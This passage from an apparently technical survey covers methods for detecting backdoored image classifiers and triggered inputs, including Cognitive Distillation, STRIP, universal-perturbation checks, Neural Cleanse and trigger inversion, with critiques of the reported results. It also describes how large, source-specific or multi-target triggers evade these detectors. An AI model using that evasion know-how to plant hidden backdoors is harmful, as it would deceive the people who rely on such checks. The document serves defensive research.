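The suspicion score is the L1 norm of the finished mask, which can range from 0 to 1,024 on a CIFAR-10 image. A low score is suspicious. To check images on a deployed network, the defender computes masks for some clean images and sets the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations below their mean norm, much as in STRIP.

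### Large triggers with small masks

Huang and colleagues ran the search on networks backdoored with eleven kinds of trigger. Three were patches or scattered pixels, and the masks isolated them. The other eight covered the whole image, but their masks were also small and often had little to do with the object in the picture. The networks seemed to rely on only part of each trigger.

To test this, they trained new networks on reduced versions of the eight large triggers, keeping only the parts the masks had selected, about 40% of the image. At test time they used the full triggers, which worked about as well as before. Forty per cent is still a large area, but it includes every pixel with a mask value above 0.05, and many of these may add little to the norm.

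This finding explains how Cognitive Distillation can detect triggers that SentiNet cannot cut out. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five network architectures, with STRIP's results from the same experiments.

| Kind of trigger | Cognitive Distillation (logits) | STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.947 | 0.977 |
| Patch with adversarial noise (CL) | 0.853 | 0.960 |
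| Watermark patch (Trojan) | 0.967 | 0.921 |
| Scattered pixels, different for each image (Dynamic) | 0.979 | 0.898 |
| Optimised noise (FC) | 0.982 | 0.770 |
| Picture blended over the image (Blend) | 0.934 | 0.830 |
| Wave pattern over the image (SIG) | 0.909 | 0.574 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.961 | 0.846 |
| Colour filter (Nashville) | 0.973 | 0.483 |
| Style transfer (DFST) | 0.898 | 0.585 |
| Smoothed frequency pattern (Smooth) | 0.890 | 0.558 |

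STRIP was better on two of the three patch triggers, but close to chance on filters and style changes. The warp here was stronger than usual, because the original settings did not produce an effective backdoor when the attacker could only poison the data. That may be why STRIP did so much better on the warp than in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

The averages also hide large differences between networks. For the ordinary patch, Cognitive Distillation had an AUROC of 1.000 on an 18-layer network and 0.776 on a 101-layer one, though the trigger worked every time on both. With the threshold one standard deviation below the clean mean, Cognitive Distillation caught 44.0% of patch-triggered images on the deeper network and flagged 14.7% of clean ones. On the same network, STRIP caught all the patch-triggered images and flagged 9.2% of clean ones. A defender usually has one network to protect,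 so the average over five is of limited use.

Huang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. Enlarging an opaque patch made detection worse, but the patch had to be about as large as the main object before it evaded the test. They also trained networks to spread their attention evenly over triggered images, but the AUROC stayed above 0.8 for patches and blended pictures. Filters and style changes produced larger masks, but these triggers then succeeded at most 40% of the time.

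### Two different assumptions

SentiNet needs a trigger that occupies a small, contiguous region and still works when moved to another image. Chou and colleagues leave open how it would handle triggers that are split into several pieces or work only on particular images. Cognitive Distillation never moves anything to another image, so it only needs the prediction to depend on a small part of the suspect image. It therefore suits many sample-specific triggers, and its AUROC was above 0.999 on ImageNet pictures with one such trigger, ISSBA.

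SentiNet should miss a source-specific trigger when the clean images come from classes other than the trigger's source classes. With such a trigger, the network's prediction depends on both the trigger and the object, so Cognitive Distillation's mask may have to keep enough of the object for the network to recognise it, which would make the mask larger and less suspicious. None of the twelve attacks in the Cognitive Distillation paper uses a source-specific trigger, so this remains untested.

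The weaker assumption can also cause false alarms, because a network can rely on a small detail even when nobody has planted a backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and examined the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks. For the classifier that predicts gender, blond hair and heavy makeup stood out most in these images, which matches a known bias in the dataset. They present finding such biases as a second use for the method. SentiNet's paste test at least checks whether the detail can override the content of other images, which blond hair probably cannot do as reliably as a trigger.

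### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most informative retest of Cognitive Distillation is *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also led the original work. It applied the method to CLIP, a kind of network that learns to match images with captions. On a convolutional network, as in the 2023 tests, the method detected most triggers well, with AUROCs of 0.972 for a patch and 0.996 for a blended picture. Its AUROC fell to 0.487 when the attacker put the patch only on images whose captions already named the target, although the backdoor worked 95% of the time.

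With a vision transformer, the AUROC for the patch dropped to 0.084, although the trigger worked on 99.8% of images. Triggered images nearly always needed larger masks than clean ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. The AUROC for the blended picture was still 0.964. So the small masks found in 2023 depended partly on the networks tested.

Cognitive Distillation is also slow. It took 11.2 hours to check the training set, while methods that look for images with unusually distant neighbours in the network's internal representation took 15 minutes on the same hardware and scored higher in nearly every test.

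SentiNet now appears mostly as a point of comparison. *TCAP* (2026) describes it as restricted to localized patterns and ineffective against blended pictures and warps, but this description is part of a comparison of assumptions, not a measured result. *SCR* (2026) compares its method with eight other detectors of poisoned training images, but not with SentiNet or Cognitive Distillation. That is weak evidence of decline, because *SCR* also omits STRIP.

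Newer methods still isolate a region of the image, but they often remove it instead of transplanting it. Abbasi and colleagues describe an early example, Februus, which cuts out the suspicious region and fills the gap before the network classifies the image. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) divide an image into segments, fill in one at a time and flag it if the predicted class changes. At best, removing the flagged segments reduced the attack success rate to 1.16%. Large regions are a problem for this method too. Removing the main object from a clean image also changes the prediction, so the method skips any segment above a certain size and can't detect a trigger that fills one.

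## Adding a universal adversarial perturbation to the suspect image

STRIP changes the prediction for a clean image by mixing it with other images. A defender who has the network's weights can use a much smaller disturbance, because they can work out which changes the network is most sensitive to. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds one universal adversarial perturbation to every suspect image. The method treats an image as clean if the prediction changes and as triggered if the prediction stays the same.

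### The procedure

The defender first computes the perturbation η from a small set X of clean images (300 in the experiments). Xue and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖η‖∞ subject to f(xᵢ + η) ≠ f(xᵢ) for every xᵢ in X

Here f(x) is the class the network predicts for x, and ‖η‖∞ is the maximum norm, the largest change η makes to any single pixel value. The defender computes η once and then applies this rule to each suspect image d:

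flag d as triggered if f(d + η) = f(d)

Checking an image means classifying it twice, once with the perturbation and once without. The same rule can clean a training set. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, removes every image whose prediction stays the same when the perturbation is added, and trains a new network on the rest.

The algorithm behind η comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. It takes a size limit ξ and a target for the share of images whose prediction should change, and builds the perturbation up gradually:

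1. Start with a perturbation of zero.
2. Take the next image in X and add the current perturbation. If the prediction has not changed, find the smallest extra change that alters it, and add that to the perturbation.
3. If the perturbation now exceeds ξ, replace it with the nearest one within the limit. With the maximum norm, this means clipping every pixel change to between −ξ and ξ.
4. Keep going through X until the share of changed predictions reaches the target.

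This algorithm solves an easier problem than the one Xue and colleagues state. It doesn't have to change every prediction, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that it finds a perturbation within the limit, but not necessarily the smallest one. The 2016 paper had already tested the maximum norm alongside the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), although Xue and colleagues present the maximum norm as their own change to the original method.

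### Error rates on three datasets

Xue and colleagues trained one backdoored network on each of three datasets. Fashion-MNIST, the only one not yet introduced, contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes.

| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success without the check | Attack success with the check | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Four 1 × 10 bars in the corners | 99.47% | 0.37% | 9.34% |
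| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 4 square | 99.77% | 0.24% | 10.18% |
| GTSRB | 4 × 4 square | 97.89% | 0.09% | 1.15% |

Subtracting the fourth column from 100% gives the detection rates they report, such as 99.76% for CIFAR-10. (For GTSRB, their conclusion has 99.01% where the subtraction gives 99.91%, probably a misprint.)

These rates leave out the harmless images on which the trigger failed. On GTSRB, the model did not assign 2.11% of triggered images to the target class. Most of these should pass the check as clean images do, so including them would raise the miss rate from 0.09% to about 2%.

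A discrepancy in the CIFAR-10 results is more serious. In a later comparison in the same paper, the false rejection rate is again 10.18%, but the attack still succeeds on 5.47% of CIFAR-10 images with the check in place, which would make the detection rate 94.53%. Xue and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also report fewer errors than STRIP on all three datasets, but the comparison used faint triggers, which STRIP's blending can easily destroy.

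### Why the perturbation must not come from the suspect image

An ordinary adversarial attack weakens whichever features support the network's current prediction for one image, such as the dog in a clean photograph of a dog or the trigger in a triggered image. The prediction changes in both cases, so the check passes both images as clean.

A universal perturbation computed from clean images avoids this problem. No image in X contains the trigger, so the search is not biased towards changes that disable it.

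Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, provide independent evidence that image-specific attacks often cancel a trigger's effect and let the network recognise the object again. They trained six CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different backdoor, and attacked images with PGD (projected gradient descent). PGD changes an image in small steps that increase the network's error, while keeping the total change within a limit. In all six networks, at least 40% of the triggered images whose prediction changed were then given their true label. If the new label were random among the nine remaining classes, the figure would be about 11%.

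Triggered images also took more steps to attack than clean ones, and Yin and colleagues use the number of steps to detect triggers. An image-specific perturbation can therefore help a detector, provided the detector records how hard the prediction was to change, not just whether it changed.

Xue and colleagues tried their own rule with three image-specific attacks: PGD, C&W (named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner) and DeepFool. C&W and DeepFool look for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

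| Attack used to make the perturbation | Triggered images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 74.4% | 58.1% |
| DeepFool | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| PGD | 91.5% | 32.2% |

A revised version of the paper reports a detection rate of 65.2% for DeepFool. Neither version's text names the dataset for these figures. The revised version describes the rates as "as low as", so each is probably the lowest rate for that attack across the three datasets. They may not be CIFAR-10 results, so comparing them with the 99.76% could be misleading.

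The last column is hard to explain. In the experiments of Xue and colleagues, C&W failed to change the prediction for more than half the clean images. Yet *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) describes C&W and DeepFool as attacks that minimise the size of the change while succeeding on every image. In that study, PGD also made each of ten ImageNet networks misclassify at least 99.2% of images when it could change each pixel value by up to 3 on the 0–255 scale. If the attacks always succeeded, the check would flag no images, clean or triggered. A tight limit on the number of steps could have weakened the attacks in Xue and colleagues' experiments, as could rounding the pixels to whole numbers, which can cancel a change that only just crosses a decision boundary. The results of Yin and colleagues are therefore better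 evidence for choosing a universal perturbation than this table is.

### False alarms equal failures of the perturbation

A universal perturbation's fooling rate is the share of clean images whose prediction it changes. The detector passes a clean image only if its prediction changes, which is the same condition. So

false rejection rate = 1 − fooling rate

and the 10.18% on CIFAR-10 means that η changed the prediction for 89.82% of clean images. The detector has no threshold to adjust. A defender can measure the false rejection rate in advance on clean images outside X, but can lower it only by finding a perturbation that fools the network more often.

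Published fooling rates therefore indicate how the detector would do on other networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations for six ImageNet networks from 10,000 images each, with pixel changes limited to 10 on the 0–255 scale. Fooling rates on new images ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%, so the detector would wrongly flag between 6.3% and 22.2% of clean images. With only 500 images, the rate for one of these networks was just over 30%, so the detector would flag nearly 70% of clean images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 500 images is less than one per class, whereas 300 images is 30 per class on CIFAR-10. A set large enough for a ten-class network may be much too small for one with many classes.

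The false rejection rate also depends on the network's architecture. *FG-UAP* (2022) tests two ways of making universal perturbations on ImageNet. Both fooled a convolutional network, ResNet50, on 95% to 96% of images. On a vision transformer, DeiT-B, one fooled the network on 85.6% of images and the other on 69.3%, which would mean false rejection rates of 14.4% and 30.7%.

The worst case for this detector is a network trained to resist such perturbations. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks before and after adding a universal perturbation of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy differs from the fooling rate, but the two accuracies set a lower bound on false rejections, because an image that the network classifies correctly both times has kept its prediction. The share of such images is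 at least the sum of the two accuracies minus 100%.

| How the Wide-ResNet was trained | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the perturbation | Lowest possible false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 96.2% | 20.2% | 16.4% |
| Against image-specific perturbations | 86.8% | 86.1% | 72.9% |
| Against a universal perturbation for each class | 94.9% | 94.8% | 89.7% |

On the last network, the detector would flag about 90% of clean images. A larger perturbation might fool the network more often, but it would also be more likely to disrupt the trigger. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) reports the same resistance on ImageNet, where a universal perturbation cut the accuracy of a normally trained AlexNet to 3.9% but failed against AlexNets trained to withstand such perturbations.

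Defenders who worry about backdoors may well have hardened their networks against adversarial examples too, as the TrojAI evaluators did. This detector would be close to useless on those networks.

Some networks resist particular perturbations without such training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares eight networks on CIFAR-10, seven of which first learned from unlabelled images. One kind of universal perturbation reduced five networks to 10–16% accuracy but left the other three at 41–51%. Other kinds brought those three down to about 10%. A defender who gets a low fooling rate should therefore try another way of making the perturbation before giving up on the method.

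All three networks in the main experiments of Xue and colleagues had backdoors. A network without one may produce more false alarms, because it may be harder to mislead. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, found that misleading a clean network takes a larger universal perturbation than misleading a backdoored one, and Fares (2024), in *Attack To Defend*, also treats high sensitivity to adversarial perturbations as a sign of a backdoor. Xue and colleagues say that a flagged image also implies that the network is backdoored, but on a clean network every flag would be false, and so would that conclusion. Even at a fooling rate of 90%, the test would flag about ten in every hundred clean images.

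### How many flags are correct

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network receives 10,000 images, of which 100 carry the trigger. At the published rates, the detector catches nearly all 100. It also flags 10.18% of the 9,900 clean images, or about 1,008, so only about 9% of the flagged images carry the trigger.

If the false rejection rate were 1% and the detector caught every triggered image, there would be 99 false alarms for every 100 correct flags, so about 50% of the flagged images would be triggered. That would require a perturbation with a fooling rate of 99%. The fooling rate on the GTSRB network is 98.85%, so about 47% of the flags would be correct with the same mix of images. The fooling rate is at most 96.4% on the ImageNet networks above.

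How much a false alarm matters depends on what the defender does with flagged images. Discarding 1,008 clean images from a large training set to remove 100 triggered ones may be acceptable, as long as the discarded images are spread across the classes. A deployed system that refuses every flagged image would turn away one legitimate input in ten.

### The false alarms may fall in one class

The false rejection rates on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are both close to 10%, and both datasets have ten classes of equal size. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the perturbation sent nearly every image to the same class, because the tenth of images already in that class would keep their prediction. GTSRB has 43 classes of unequal size, averaging 2.3% of the images, so a rate of 1.15% would fit one of the smaller classes.

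Universal perturbations often behave this way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that theirs moved most images into a few classes, which they called dominant labels, although the algorithm doesn't favour any particular class. In the 2025 comparison of self-supervised networks, many of the CIFAR-10 accuracies are at or very near 10%, which a network gets by assigning every image to one class. The effect was weaker when Benz and colleagues tested a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. The perturbation lowered accuracy in every class except "bird", but the network still classified 20.9% of all images correctly, so it can't have assigned all of them to one class.

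In a backdoored network, the dominant class may well be the attacker's target class. Xu and colleagues found that universal perturbations computed from backdoored networks tend to exploit the shortcut the trigger created from all classes to the target class, so these perturbations are useful for inspecting networks.

Suppose η sends every image to the target class t. Then f(d + η) = t for every suspect image, and the rule

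flag d if f(d + η) = f(d)

becomes

flag d if f(d) = t

The detector would now flag every image that the network assigns to the target class. It would catch every working trigger, even if η disrupted the trigger, because η would itself cause the network to assign the image to that class. It would also flag every genuine member of the class. On CIFAR-10, this would give a detection rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of about 10%, close to the published 99.76% and 10.18%.

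That would still identify the target class. But if the target class were "stop sign", the detector could not distinguish a real stop sign from another sign carrying the trigger. Someone using it to clean a training set would delete nearly every stop sign.

Xue and colleagues do not break down their false alarms by class, so their results are compatible both with this account and with a trigger that withstands the perturbation. False alarms would be easier to handle if the dominant class were not the target class. Some flagged images would then be predicted as the dominant class and others as the target class, and a defender could recognise the first group from a test on clean images. A defender could also compute several universal perturbations and flag only images whose prediction stays the same under all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained quite different perturbations for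 the same network by shuffling the order of the images in X. Using several perturbations would reduce false alarms only if they favoured different classes.

### Why the trigger might survive

In the revised version of their paper, Xue and colleagues argue that a perturbation with a small maximum norm alters only a limited number of pixels and is therefore unlikely to touch the trigger. But a small maximum norm only restricts how much each pixel changes, "with no limit on the number of pixels that are modified", as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains. For example, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8 on the 0–255 scale has a maximum norm of 8.

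Minimising the maximum norm favours changing many pixels. Once the perturbation changes one pixel by 8, it can change all the others by up to 8 without increasing the norm, and each of those changes can help fool the network.

The reported size of the perturbation allows a rough check. For CIFAR-10, Xue and colleagues give an L2 norm of 3.05, apparently with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the perturbation changed all of them equally, each change would be

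3.05 / √3,072 ≈ 0.055

or about 14 on the 0–255 scale. If it changed only a tenth of the values, each change would have to be about 0.174, or 44 on that scale. For a given L2 norm, then, altering fewer pixels means a larger maximum norm, the opposite of what the argument requires.

Their other explanation is that the perturbation acts on the regions that matter for recognising clean images, and that these regions do not include the trigger. This is more plausible if "regions" means features rather than places in the image. The perturbation is the same array of numbers for every image, so it can't adjust to objects that appear in different positions, and it probably changes the pixels under the trigger as well. The trigger may survive simply because training tied it very strongly to the target class and the search for the perturbation was not designed to weaken it. The shortcut described by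 Xu and colleagues would have the same effect, since the perturbation would then push triggered images towards the class they are already in. Xue and colleagues did not measure how much η weakens the trigger's influence, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Trigger sizes and patterns tested

Xue and colleagues also varied the size of the trigger. The table gives the share of triggered images that still reached the target class after the check.

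| Dataset | Smallest trigger | Middle trigger | Largest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.35% (1 × 4) | 0.33% (1 × 6) | 0.25% (1 × 8) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93% (2 × 2) | 0.30% (4 × 4) | 0.25% (6 × 6) |
| GTSRB | 1.75% (2 × 2) | 0.93% (4 × 4) | 0.40% (6 × 6) |

Misses rose as the trigger shrank, which Xue and colleagues attribute to small triggers being easier to disturb. This counts against the claim that η leaves the trigger's pixels unchanged, but the effect is small, with a difference of 0.68 percentage points between the 2 × 2 and 6 × 6 squares on CIFAR-10.

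A test of two trigger shapes gave a similar result. With a square of 16 pixels, the attack still succeeded on 0.70% of Fashion-MNIST images, 1.42% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.52% of GTSRB images. With a cross of seven pixels, it succeeded on 1.80%, 1.55% and 0.77%. The CIFAR-10 figure for the square is nearly five times the 0.30% in the size test, although both triggers have 16 pixels. Differences between experiments can be as large as the effect of trigger size, so a single miss rate such as 0.24% is not precise to two decimal places.

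Every trigger in these tests was a small pattern that stayed the same from image to image. The largest square covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image. Xue and colleagues did not test a picture blended over the whole image, a warp, a pattern that differs from image to image, or a patch that works only on certain classes.

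## Searching the model for a perturbation that acts like a trigger

A defender who has no suspect image can also use the shortcut that Xu and colleagues described to inspect the network itself. For each class, the defender searches for a single change that makes the network classify nearly all clean images as that class, then records the size of the change. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

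Researchers call this search trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion. It produces a targeted universal perturbation, which must move all the images into the chosen class, whereas the detector of Xue and colleagues accepted any perturbation that changed the predictions.

Wang and colleagues express the idea behind Neural Cleanse as an inequality. Let δ_c be the size of the smallest change that moves images from all other classes into class c. If a trigger of size |T| sends every image to the target class, then

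δ_target ≤ |T| ≪ δ_c for every other class c

The first part must be true, because the trigger itself is a change that moves every image into the target class. The second part is an assumption, and it fails if the attacker uses a large trigger or if it is easy to move images into a class that has no backdoor.

### A mask and a pattern for every class

For each class c, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

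Σₓ ℓ(c, f((1 − m)·x + m·t)) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over clean images x, and f gives the network's class probabilities. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives class c a high probability. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, so it penalises large triggers.

The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ were 0, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of class c, which would work on any network. If λ were very large, the mask would stay almost empty and the images would keep their original classes. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the network assigns more than 99% of clean images to class c. This requirement is poorly suited to a backdoor that works on far fewer images.

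Fractional mask values let the search follow the gradient and shrink the mask gradually. The method runs one search per class, so a network without a fixed list of classes, such as CLIP, needs a different kind of target.

### The anomaly index

The N searches produce N mask sizes. Neural Cleanse measures how far each one lies from the median, using the median absolute deviation (MAD) as its unit:

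anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD is the median distance between the sizes and their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a ten-class network gives masks of size 20, 85, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 104, 108 and 110. The median is 96.5. The distances from it, in order of size, are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 7.5, 11.5, 11.5, 13.5 and 76.5, so the MAD is 7. The index of the smallest mask is

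76.5 / (1.4826 × 7) ≈ 7.4

and Neural Cleanse flags that class. If the smallest mask were 80 instead of 20, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would be 16.5 / 10.38 ≈ 1.6. Neural Cleanse would then miss the backdoor, even though the target class still has the smallest mask. In this example it flags only masks smaller than about 76.

The median makes the index fairly resistant to the outliers it is meant to find. The standard deviation of the original ten sizes is about 26, mostly because of the mask of size 20, so that mask would be only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. But the median works only when most classes are clean. With five target classes of sizes 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 and five clean ones of sizes 98, 100, 104, 108 and 110, the median is 63 and the MAD is 40, so the smallest mask has an index of 0.7.

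The cutoff of 2 does not depend on the number of classes. Wang and colleagues write that a value above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but that probability applies to a single class. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the lower limit. A clean ten-class network would then have roughly a one in five chance of at least one false flag, and a clean network with 1,283 classes would have about 29 false flags. In their experiments, the backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 classes had 23. Its clean counterpart had none, so mask sizes do not always follow a normal distribution.

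### What Neural Cleanse reconstructed

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean versions. They built four of the backdoored ones themselves, using white squares as triggers. Other researchers had released the remaining two, whose triggers were designed to excite particular neurons. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored networks and below 2 for all the clean ones.

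| Network | Classes | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square faces | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark faces | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the attacker's and looked similar, but in the last two it was much smaller, appeared elsewhere and looked different. Neural Cleanse finds a compact pattern that activates the backdoor, and this pattern may differ from the one the attacker used to train the network.

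This matters when the defender uses the reconstructed trigger. Wang and colleagues used it to detect triggered images by finding the neurons it activated most strongly and flagging images that also activated them. At a false rejection rate of 5%, this detector missed less than 1.63% of triggered images on each of the first four networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the last two. The difference mattered less for retraining. They briefly retrained each network on clean images, adding the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them but keeping the correct labels. Afterwards, the attacker's trigger succeeded on at most 6.7% of images in all six networks.

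The search is slow when there are many classes. It took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, for YouTube Face, and could take up to 17 days for the largest face networks. Wang and colleagues cut the YouTube Face time to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early, then finishing only the 100 most promising and 100 random ones.

However, stopping early can discard the target class. Reese and colleagues describe one network from the TrojAI programme in which the target class's mask stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm, a method developed in the programme, deals with this by choosing which class to work on next, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly but sometimes picking others at random. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than methods that search every class in full.

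### Large triggers, many targets and chosen sources

Wang and colleagues also tested triggers that break their assumptions. On the traffic-sign network, they enlarged the white square from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. Above 14 × 14, or 19% of the image, the reconstructed mask was no smaller than those of the clean classes. The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, because a mask must be larger to send images from more classes to a single clean class.

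When there were several target classes, the outlier test failed before the search did. On the traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. The searches still recovered the correct triggers, and all the target classes had smaller masks than the clean ones. A person looking at the patterns could have recognised the attack even though the anomaly index did not reveal it.

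When nine triggers had the same target class, each run found only one of them. Three rounds of detection and retraining brought the success rates of all nine below 5%.

A source-specific trigger does not meet the requirement that one pattern work on images from all other classes. For such triggers, Wang and colleagues propose searching separately for every pair of source and target classes. They report that this worked on an MNIST network with one such pair, but leave a detailed evaluation to later work.

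### Searching over pairs of classes

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) tests each pair of source class s and target class c. The detector searches for a small perturbation v that, when added to clean images from s, makes the model classify at least 80% of them as c. The search uses no mask, so v can change every pixel slightly or a few pixels strongly.

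The search starts with v = 0 and follows the gradient that raises the average probability of class c. It stops once 80% of the images have moved to class c. The objective does not penalise the size of v, but Xiang and colleagues found that starting from zero and stopping early was enough to keep v small for pairs with a backdoor.

A network with K classes has K(K − 1) ordered pairs, or 90 for CIFAR-10. The detector takes the reciprocal of each perturbation's size, r = 1/‖v‖, so an unusually small perturbation gives an unusually large r. It then tests the largest value as follows:

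1. Set aside the K − 1 largest values, because a single target class can have at most K − 1 source classes.
2. Fit a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves for positive numbers, to the rest. The fit takes into account that all these values lie below the ones set aside.
3. Calculate the probability that the largest of K(K − 1) values from this distribution would be at least as large as the observed maximum:

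p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

4. Flag the network if p is below 0.05.

Here G(r) is the probability that a single value from the distribution is at most r. The exponent corrects for the number of pairs, whereas the anomaly index of Neural Cleanse does not correct for the number of classes. With 90 pairs, the largest value must exceed about 99.94% of the fitted distribution before the detector flags the network. The formula treats the pairs as independent, although pairs with the same target class probably are not.

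Reliable detection depended on setting values aside before fitting the distribution. When Xiang and colleagues fitted it to all 90 values, the detection rate fell from at least 92% to about half, because the backdoored pairs distorted the distribution they were compared with.

The experiment used four groups of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One kind of trigger changed four pixels, and another was an invisible checkerboard that changed half of the pixels by about 1.3 on the 0–255 scale. The table compares the basic version of the method with Neural Cleanse at its default λ, with the target lowered to 80% of images for both.

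| Networks | Class-pair search | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 92% detected | 36% detected |
| Checkerboard, one source class | 92% detected | 16% detected |
| Checkerboard, nine source classes | 100% detected | 100% detected |
| No backdoor | 0% wrongly flagged | 16% wrongly flagged |

The class-pair search had to name the correct source and target classes for a detection to count, while Neural Cleanse had to name only the target. Neural Cleanse did well when the trigger worked on all nine other classes and badly when it was meant for only one, as its objective would suggest. Its false alarm rate of 16% is close to the one in five expected for ten classes. The class-pair search raised no false alarms on 25 networks, but with so few networks, the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

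In many of the networks, a trigger trained on one source class also sent images from other classes to the target, which Xiang and colleagues call collateral damage. This can help a detector because there are more source-target pairs to find, but it makes it harder to identify which source class the attacker chose.

They then made the checkerboard six times stronger, with an L2 norm of 1.2, nearly as large as the average perturbation of 1.24 that clean pairs needed. The detector still flagged all 25 networks, because it found faint checkerboards with a norm of about 0.1 that also activated the backdoor. Its success therefore depends on the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which may be much weaker than the attacker's trigger. With the opaque squares on traffic signs, however, the smallest working pattern grew along with the trigger.

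### Searching without gradients

Neural Cleanse and the class-pair search need the network's weights to compute gradients. B3D and AEVA are designed for defenders who can only send images to the network and read its output.

B3D needs the output probabilities. It searches for a mask and a pattern as Neural Cleanse does, but tries many random variations and moves towards those that lower the loss. If θ describes the current trigger and L is the loss, an estimate of this kind has the form

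gradient ≈ (1/(nσ)) Σₖ L(θ + σεₖ)·εₖ

where the n directions εₖ are random and σ sets how far each variation goes. Directions that raise the loss a lot get a large weight, and the search steps the opposite way. This takes many classifications. With 50 variations and 100 images, one step would need 5,000, and 1,000 steps for each of ten classes would need 50 million.

AEVA needs only the model's predicted label. For each class, it estimates which pixels matter most for pushing images across the boundary into that class, then checks the estimates for an extreme peak. A compact trigger produces such a peak because a few pixels have much more influence than the rest. A faint pattern spread over the whole image should be harder to detect this way.

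### Reconstructing triggers in feature space

The mask-and-pattern formula can't describe warps or colour filters, and neither can one fixed perturbation added to every image. But each of these triggers must change the network's activations in some consistent way to send different images to the same class. This suggests searching for that change inside the network instead of in the image.

Xiang and colleagues tried a simple version, searching for a perturbation to add to the output of the first convolutional layer instead of to the pixels. This detected 88%, 100% and 100% of the backdoored networks in the three groups above, without flagging any clean network. It also handled triggers that replace a patch of the image, which their original pixel search did not.

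Later methods constrain the search more. *FeatureRE*, as Reese and colleagues describe it, assumes that the activations of triggered images lie in a hyperplane, a flat slice of feature space, at right angles to the features of clean images. It searches for an image transformation that produces such activations. It correctly classified 93% of networks in tests that included patch and warp triggers.

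*UNICORN* treats every trigger as a replacement of some elements of the input, which may be pixels or something else, such as frequencies. The method therefore learns a transformation into another space, along with the mask and pattern to apply there. Across eight attacks, its reconstructed triggers succeeded on 95.6% of images. That figure measures how well the triggers work rather than how accurately the method detects backdoors, because a search can also find patterns that work well on a clean network.

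BTI-DBF separates the network's features into those that support normal classification and those that serve the backdoor. It then trains a second network to alter images so that they activate the backdoor.

In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) tested UNICORN and BTI-DBF as baselines for their own method. They used ten clean and ten backdoored networks for each attack and ran each detector five times on each network. The attacker poisoned only as many training images as a working backdoor required. A detection counted only if the detector also named the correct target class.

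Among CIFAR-10 networks whose trigger was a warp, UNICORN detected 56% and Neural Cleanse 26%. When the trigger was a pattern that differs from image to image, UNICORN detected 34% and Neural Cleanse 44%. UNICORN wrongly flagged 48% of clean networks, compared with 28% for Neural Cleanse. BTI-DBF flagged every clean network until Yang and colleagues added a stricter threshold, after which it flagged 60% of them and detected 20% of the networks with a warp trigger. The wider search covers more kinds of trigger, but it can also find more shortcuts that nobody planted.

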